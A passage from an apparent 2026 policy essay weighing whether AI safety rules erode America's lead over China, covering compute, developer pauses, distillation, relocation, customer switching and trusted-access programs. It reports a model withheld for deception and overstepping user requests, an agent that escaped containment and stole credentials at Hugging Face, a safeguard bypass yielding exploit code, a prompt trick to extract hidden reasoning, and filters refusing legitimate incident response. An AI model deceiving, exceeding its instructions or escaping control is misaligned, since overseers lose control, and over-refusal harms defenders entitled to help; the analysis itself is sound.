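The American advantage now looks somewhat smaller than tenfold. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022. China has 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because many of its chips are weaker models. The American lead is therefore about 7.2 to 1, and losing 2 percent of American compute to safeguards would reduce it to about 7.1 to 1. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so the advantage isn't about to disappear.

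The estimate is much more sensitive to the cost than to the size of the lead. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that there will be ten such burdens. One burden that added 10 percent to the price of a training run would take about 29 days to make up. Ten would double the price, halve the lead and take about seven months to make up, which is longer than the lower of Sacks's two figures for the whole American lead.

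### What a budget leaves out

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's premises but says he has measured the wrong thing. Hiring evaluators is cheap, but the post argues that the larger burden falls on everyone else in the company, who must wait for approvals and coordinate with another department. It argues that Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, slows the business by far more than its 2.5 percent share of the staff.

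Friction of this kind could matter more than a higher training bill because delays from slower research accumulate. A developer whose research goes 2.5 percent slower falls 18 days behind over two years. Alexander allowed for friction when he raised his figure from a thousandth to a hundredth, but he relied on what a few insiders told him. Strange Loop Canon has no measurement either. Facebook's lawyers deal with privacy, competition and much else, so their effect on the company is weak evidence about the effect of publishing a safety framework. The leading AI companies also already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models, as the blog concedes, so the laws are responsible only for what they add to that.

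Strange Loop Canon also objects that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire may not want to work under more compliance rules. But safeguards may attract many researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that many of the company's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that rivals took an interest in those practices after losing candidates over them. He is describing his own company, but he has seen the choices candidates made.

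The other objection is that rules tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security did after September 11, 2001. Alexander agrees that safety rules may one day be strong enough to slow American AI substantially. He also worries about rules on AI users, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which as passed would have made schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems every year for discrimination. A rule like that burdens thousands of small users, and a compute advantage doesn't help them comply. If China's strategy is to put slightly worse models to use faster, as Alexander believes, rules on users could set America back more than rules on the handful of companies that train frontier models.

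### Two companies hold themselves back

The clearest delays of 2026 came from the developers themselves. In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision.

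Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of such a lead. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was a slight underestimate.

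The two figures differ so much because Anthropic stopped one training run and kept doing research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in December and use the improvements in January. The six weeks may still matter commercially, since a rival could release a better product in the meantime and win customers. The pause may also have delayed the company less than it seems. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't tell.

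On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

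This loss is hard to attribute entirely to safety measures. OpenAI might have withheld the model for commercial reasons alone, because businesses don't want a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions working unsupervised in their accounts. The gap was also short, since OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Neither company was obeying a law, so repealing SB 53 would not have brought either model forward. Stricter measures, which exist mostly as proposals, could cause much longer delays. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning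 AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Their result and Lifland's are not independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more drastic measure, a 15 percent cap that would shift most compute away from research on making models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
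| Safety duties that add 1 to 2 percent to training costs | 3 to 6 days | Partly law in three states |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Anthropic's choice |
| 14-day wait before a new model assists research | 2 to 5 weeks | Anthropic's experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | Proposal |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Proposal |

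These estimates concern different milestones, and those for the waiting periods assume that developers apply them throughout a period of very fast progress, so only the rough sizes are comparable. Even so, the delay that worries opponents concerned about China is about a year for the compute cap and closer to a week for SB 53, unless friction is much worse than Alexander thinks.

### Chips make a bigger difference

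Alexander compared safety rules with the sale of American chips to China. He used projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, America would add 10 times as much, and if the government also let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China, about twice as much.

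By the same conversion as before, going from a tenfold advantage to a twofold one means losing about 16 months, some 80 times the six days lost to a 2 percent rise in training costs. This comparison makes the safety rules look a little better than they should, because the projections cover one year's new chips and not everything each country owns. Correcting for that would not bring the 16 months anywhere near six days.

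Alexander complains that some of the people who warn most strongly about safety rules, including Sacks, have also worked to loosen the chip controls. Supporters of chip sales reply that without those sales, China will build its own chip industry sooner or learn to do more with less compute. Alexander thinks China will build that industry whatever America sells it. Strange Loop Canon disagrees with him about regulation but agrees that the embargo is probably good, even though it helps the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

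### Distillation

Chinese developers can also catch up by using American models to train their own, through a method called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill without its developer having to repeat the research behind it. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

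In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it had attributed nearly 200 million exchanges to five campaigns, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million between May and July (Сизов, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, 2026). Some of the campaigns targeted Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows users only in summary. One attacker told Claude that it was an expert translator and asked it to translate its working memory into Japanese.

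American security agencies made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and said distillation was the core of their development strategy. It described a gray market of proxies, known as transfer stations, that hide where a request comes from. The agencies say distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times, but they don't say by how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges reflects a company's effort and is a poor measure of how much it learned from them.

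Still, if distillation matters even moderately, it is a reason to keep some safeguards. Developers catch distillers by looking for accounts that behave alike, send unusual volumes of requests or keep trying to extract the model's reasoning, and they use much the same monitoring and account bans against criminals. A company that gave up monitoring to compete better would make its models easier for competitors to copy. Better protection of the weights also makes outright theft harder, which is one reason Alexander thought that safety rules might even lengthen the American lead.

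Monitoring has not stopped distillation. The jump from 16 million exchanges to nearly 200 million may reflect more distillation, better detection or both. Anthropic has claimed that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation attacks. The company would benefit from both measures, and its claim doesn't separate their effects.

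Filters on American models may also weaken the foreign models that a refused attacker might turn to. When British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model was much worse at exploiting software flaws than its general ability would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as the cause. The president's science adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the answers Moonshot collected would have contained little about hacking. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking, and a single model can't settle which explanation is correct.

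Distillation also means that slowing American developers slows Chinese ones to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose that a delay of d months in America causes a delay of f × d months in China. The lead then shrinks by

d × (1 − f)

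months. If f were one third, a six-week delay would cost four weeks of lead. Nobody has a good estimate of f, but it would have to be zero for the usual assumption, that every American delay is a Chinese gain of the same size, to hold.

### Could a developer leave the country?

A company that found American rules unbearable might prefer to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop it and probably would. The argument concerns a company that wants to escape American control entirely, which would require moving its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country.

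The Export Administration Regulations cover advanced AI chips, and moving a controlled chip out of the United States counts as exporting it even if the owner doesn't change. The president can tighten these rules without asking Congress. Smuggling wouldn't help much, since a frontier developer would need millions of chips and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time.

For money and intellectual property, Redwood relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act allows the government to block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and a move abroad would almost certainly involve such transactions. The courts recently limited the act by ruling against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood thinks the ruling matters little here because tariffs are taxes, while blocking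 a transaction is a prohibition. A company might still argue that its own wish to leave is not a threat from abroad, but Redwood expects the courts to read that phrase broadly.

If the company abandoned its American property and started again elsewhere, it would need data centers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of them, and almost all of their AI data centers are in the United States. China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers in the world (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Washington could press chipmakers not to supply the company, because they depend on American equipment and software. Banks that do business in America would also have to refuse the company's business, so even paying salaries would be difficult.

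This is a strong argument about a sudden departure by Anthropic or OpenAI, and it makes any threat to leave much weaker. But it is a forecast, and Redwood has no example of a frontier developer trying to leave. Redwood also shows only that the government could keep a company in the country against its will. If founders come to expect that, some may decide not to start their companies in America.

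The argument that export controls keep developers from moving abroad is weakest for new firms, because the controls can't restrain a founder who has no American chips, investors or data centers. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris in 2023, which shows that serious AI companies can begin outside the United States. But they chose a place with more AI regulation than America, so Mistral is poor evidence that founders leave to avoid regulation.

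Redwood concedes that individual researchers can probably leave with their own money. It doubts that their knowledge alone would be enough to compete with American companies, but a rival that already has chips could make good use of it. Restrictions on research, such as the security clearances that the NSA was considering for cryptographers, seem more likely than safety frameworks to make researchers leave.

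Gradual moves abroad may not provoke the backlash that Redwood predicts in its few sentences on them. A company can open an office in London one year and rent a data center in the Gulf the next, each for ordinary business reasons and perhaps with Washington's approval. Much of the company could be abroad before anyone called it a departure. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but that rule no longer exists.

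Moving may not free a company from the rules. New York's RAISE Act covers models that companies develop or deploy in the state, and the European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. To avoid these laws, a developer would also have to give up its customers in those places.

### Carbon prices

Economists have studied leakage for longest in climate policy, where the rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home.

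Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies in 2014, most of them simulations, and found carbon leakage rates of 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14, for policies without border protection. Estimates from observed data are similar or lower. A 2024 OECD study of 140 countries put the average at about 13 percent, and in 2019 Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing. So for every 100 tons of emissions that a carbon price cuts at home, global emissions fall by roughly 85 tons or more.

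Carbon leakage is low partly because factories are expensive to move and energy is a small share of costs in most industries. The same reasoning applies to frontier developers, whose data centers cost billions of dollars and whose safety duties cost perhaps a hundredth as much as a training run, but not to their customers, who can change models in an afternoon. Leakage is also low partly because Europe gave free emission permits to the industries most likely to move, so the low rates don't prove that strict rules never drive companies away.

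Since January 2026 the European Union has been charging importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, so moving production abroad no longer avoids the carbon price. A similar rule for AI would cover every model sold to Americans, wherever it was trained. That could work for a foreign company with American customers whose accounts can be monitored, but not for a model that anybody can download, because the file doesn't pass through customs.

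### Encryption in the 1990s

American controls on encryption are a less comforting precedent. For much of the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies generally could not export it without a license. Netscape therefore made two versions of its browser, one for Americans with 128-bit keys and one for foreigners with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the foreign version was weaker by a factor of 2^88. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of its encrypted messages in eight days using computers available to him at work.

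Foreign companies supplied encryption that American companies could not. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some American work also moved abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, set up an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two Australian programmers who had written a widely used free encryption library. RSA kept its headquarters in America but put the part of its business affected by the controls in Australia, a kind of gradual move that Redwood's argument covers least well.

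The government relaxed most of the export controls on encryption in January 2000. They had probably delayed the spread of strong encryption for some years. In 1996 a National Research Council committee had recommended loosening them gradually but not abolishing them. The controls also left a weakness behind. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

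Encryption moved abroad easily because the mathematics was public and a few good programmers could turn it into a product. Training a frontier model takes a data center full of chips that few countries can obtain, so the encryption precedent is a poor guide to whether OpenAI could rebuild in Australia. It is a better guide to the NSA's proposed limits on cryptographic research, where researchers can work almost anywhere, and to rules about who may buy a finished product. Foreign customers in the 1990s wanted strong encryption, and when American companies could not sell it to them, many could buy it elsewhere.

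## Do customers switch to foreign models when American ones are restricted?

Customers may have turned to foreign AI models in the summer of 2026, much as buyers of encryption turned to foreign products in the 1990s. In June the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and a strong Chinese model came out the next day. In July the American platform Hugging Face used that Chinese model to investigate a break-in, because American models had refused the work. The July case involved a filter blocking one customer's requests, whereas the government's action in June had cut off all customers of the two models.

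### The Fable and Mythos suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters sent cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive security. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the program, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

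On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, called this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

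The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, though Anthropic was not a neutral judge.

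On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but Anthropic admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

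The government intervened because it thought Fable's safeguards were too weak, so a company that dropped its filters would have run a greater risk of losing customers in the same way.

### Was GLM-5.2 a response?

The Chinese model was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the market's reply to the order and date its release to June 13, while CAISI (2026) gives June 16 in its assessment of the model. The dates differ because Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service access on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). A company that wanted to run the model on its own computers therefore had to wait until four days after the order.

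Z.ai cannot have built the model in response, because training a model with 753 billion parameters takes too long, but it may have timed the launch as a response and certainly chose its message as one. "The path to AGI must never be enclosed by high walls," its founder, Jie Tang, said at the launch, as quoted by Invezz (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. The Japanese company Sakana more bluntly advertised its own new model as free of the risk of export controls.

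Graylin and Rosenwasser think the episode damaged trust in American companies, and that the companies will find it hard to win back. They note that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. But the Emirati model, K2-Think, came out in September 2025, nine months before the order, so it is evidence that governments already liked Chinese open-weight models and can't be used to judge the order's effect.

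Nobody has published a count of Fable customers who moved to a Chinese model that June. They could also have switched to another American model, such as Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But in the same month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved. A foreign bank or ministry may have concluded that access to any American frontier model could be restricted.

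The order may also have driven away people who build the models. Gary Marcus predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, as much as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, so a long ban on foreign nationals would have kept many engineers from doing their own work. This ban lasted 18 days, probably too short a time to make many people emigrate.

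### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, an OpenAI agent that had escaped containment got into Hugging Face's systems. It used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploads. It then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

The agent that attacked Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company wanted an AI model to read. Its security team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The investigation required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the models' filters blocked. The filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

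This is the clearest documented case of an American customer switching to a Chinese model because of a safeguard, since the customer itself explained why it switched. But running GLM-5.2 in-house also meant that the stolen credentials in the log weren't sent to an outside provider. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, both to avoid refusals and to protect such data. It might have preferred a local model for the next incident even if Claude hadn't refused in this one.

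Hugging Face also wasn't a typical customer. It had the hardware and staff to run a 1.5-terabyte model at short notice, and its business depends on open models. Its co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". The company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

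The incident raised fears that American safeguards would drive customers to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* (2026). By then, Zhipu's share price had risen nearly ninefold since January, but most of those six months came before either episode.

### What OpenRouter's figures count

OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. It publishes how much each model is used, so people often cite it for claims about market share. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026.

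The figure is a share of the leading models on one service, OpenRouter. Its users can change models by editing a line of code, so they are likely to respond to a lower price or a new release faster than most customers. OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy from the developers or from a cloud provider. It also leaves out anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, as Hugging Face did in the best-documented switch caused by a safeguard.

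OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some models use many more of them than others to do the same job. GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per task in one set of tests, compared with 26,000 for its predecessor, GLM-5.1, as Willison notes. If every GLM-5.1 user upgraded and kept doing the same work, the traffic would rise by

43,000 ÷ 26,000 − 1 ≈ 65 percent

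without a single customer having left an American model.

A share of tokens is also quite different from a share of revenue. Most providers on OpenRouter charged $4.40 for a million tokens of GLM-5.2's output in June, while Anthropic charged $25 for Opus. Suppose, for illustration, that all the Chinese traffic cost the first price and all the rest cost the second. A Chinese share of 61 percent of tokens would then be

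(0.61 × 4.40) ÷ (0.61 × 4.40 + 0.39 × 25) ≈ 22 percent

of the money. That is still a large loss of business in eighteen months or so, but it's a loss of the cheaper part.

Timing is another reason not to attribute the 61 percent to safeguards, since much of the growth came before the June order and Fable's unusually strict filters. In March, *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, was already explaining the spread of Chinese models by their low prices and published weights. By then, developers had made more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen on Hugging Face.

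### Why American companies use Chinese models

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models in American business. They found that companies already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so we can't infer from them what share of American companies use Chinese models.

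Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Sales figures would therefore not include this use.

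Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognized the underlying model. Cursor's customers had therefore started using Chinese technology without deciding to, and no survey of their preferences would have detected the change.

The committees attribute customers' adoption of Chinese models to cost, customization and performance close to the frontier. American companies can cut the prices of their closed models, but they cannot fully match the customization, because a customer who wants to retrain a model and run it on its own servers needs the weights. The committees asked whether American companies faced a choice between "expensive or proprietary U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee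 on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They mainly recommend a national effort to build American open-weight models. Nvidia was already expanding its range of open models, and the startup Thinking Machines had released its first in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Filters against hacking and biological weapons probably didn't push Airbnb towards Qwen, because a guest's refund request doesn't trigger them. Coding is a less clear case, because Fable's new filter interrupts some harmless debugging.

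| Customer | Use of the Chinese model | Main reason | Would looser filters have kept the customer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Customer support | Cost and speed, with weights it could adapt | Probably not |
| Anysphere | Base for its own coding model | It needed weights to build on | No |
| Hugging Face | Reading an attack log | American models refused | Probably, for that job |
| A foreign buyer alarmed by the June order | Anything important | Fear of losing access overnight | No |

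The reason given for Airbnb is the company's own, as relayed by MeriTalk. The last row describes the customers Sakana was addressing, not a known company.

Open weights offer more reliable access, but only to the version a company has already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that some new Chinese licenses make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but would need six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system.

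### How to measure the effect of a filter

The June suspension is a poor natural experiment because Fable 5 disappeared and GLM-5.2 arrived within a day of each other, so either could have caused a rise in the use of Chinese models that month. The suspension also removed the whole model, so it provides little evidence about whether customers switch when a model stays available but refuses some requests.

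The developers could do much better with their own records. A filter of this kind typically gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Requests that score just above and just below it are nearly alike, so the customers who sent them should differ mainly in whether the filter stopped them. Let A be the share of customers just above the threshold who cut their spending over the next month, and B the share just below who did. The effect of being blocked is then

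A − B.

If A were 9 percent and B were 6 percent, the filter would have driven away about 3 percent of the customers it blocked, and another 6 percent would have cut back anyway. Cheaper rivals and new Chinese releases can't explain the gap, because they affect both groups equally. The method measures the effect only for borderline requests, but those are the ones a slightly looser filter would let through. Someone would also have to ask the customers where they went, because the method can't show that.

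A service such as OpenRouter, which can see where its users go, could compare different kinds of work instead. Suppose the Chinese share of security work rose from 30 to 45 percent after a filter became stricter, while the Chinese share of other work rose from 30 to 40 percent. Price and general quality should affect both, so the estimated effect of the filter would be

(45 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 5 percentage points.

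The best date to examine would be July 1, when Fable 5 came back with its stricter filter. The comparison would mislead if a Chinese model released around then was especially good at security work. Researchers could check for this by looking at customers whom the American developers had exempted from the filters. If exempt customers moved to Chinese models as fast as the others did, the filter was not the reason.

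Safeguards can also lose customers in ways other than refusals. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledges that this is a real disadvantage with customers. A law firm or hospital might object to that policy without ever having a request refused, and neither calculation would include it.

### Trusted access

The usual proposal for keeping customers like Hugging Face is to give vetted users a less restricted version of a model, which is called trusted access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that American developers should rethink who gets access to what rather than abandon safety. Trusted access should reduce C, the cost of a safeguard, by letting defenders work. If the vetting is good, it barely reduces D, the harm the safeguard prevents.

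OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April, it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. As of June, there were three levels of access. Anybody could use GPT-5.5 to review code and fix flaws. Vetted defenders could also use it to analyze malware and confirm vulnerabilities. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber to write exploits and to test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. OpenAI decides whom to approve based on the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and customers can't buy approval.

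Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which began in April and now also has three tiers. Anthropic says organizations with enterprise or developer accounts can apply for any tier, while subscribers to cheaper plans are eligible for one called Defense Access. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying as an individual and mentions that the company has a parallel program for the life sciences.

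Vetting can be quick. One security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning was approved that afternoon, according to AppSec Santa (2026), though this is a single case and neither company seems to promise a response time. Even an afternoon is long when an attacker is already inside, so the programs help most if a company joins before it needs them. Both programs existed when the agent broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program only afterwards, and announced this on July 21.

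Some defenders are still left out. OpenAI doesn't let customers pass their access on to third parties or build it into products, so a small firm that relies on a security vendor's software gains nothing from the vendor's approval. When Fable 5 came out, Box complained in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* that Anthropic defined defenders too narrowly, leaving out business security teams, online software providers and the volunteers who maintain open-source code. Box is itself an online software provider, but Anthropic seems to have accepted part of its criticism. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), in August the company put Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning product, promised to make it available through partners' security tools and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.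 Academics who study attacks face the difficulty Hanna Foerster described.

Privacy is another obstacle. Anthropic says an earlier version of its program required members to let it retain their data, and approval by OpenAI does not exempt a customer from data retention either. A company in Hugging Face's position, with a log containing many live credentials, might therefore pass the vetting and still prefer to run a model on its own servers.

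Foreign defenders also risk losing access because Washington can decide who counts as trusted. When the government began to relax the June order, it restored American organizations' access to Mythos 5 first, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A British hospital or a Japanese bank that had passed every check could still have lost the model, so it would have had good reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve.

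## How far behind are the models anyone can download?

In 2026, British and American government testers found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones, depending on the model and the test. A hospital that keeps a downloaded model in reserve is limited to what that model can do, and so is a criminal who turns to one after Claude refuses to help.

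### Measuring a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to give open and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026. On one set of hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, so its lag was 4.3 months.

Two models seldom tie on every test, so CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for grading exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability

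p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If the ability equals the difficulty, the chance of success is one half. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, that model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were therefore higher by a factor of

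10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so eight months is an estimate of the overall lag, which may be longer or shorter in any one of them.

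### The hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

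The lower end of the new range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 require someone with ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

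The upper end of AISI's headline range comes from a test called "The Last Ones", in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on this test must therefore be more than seven months, which is outside AISI's range.

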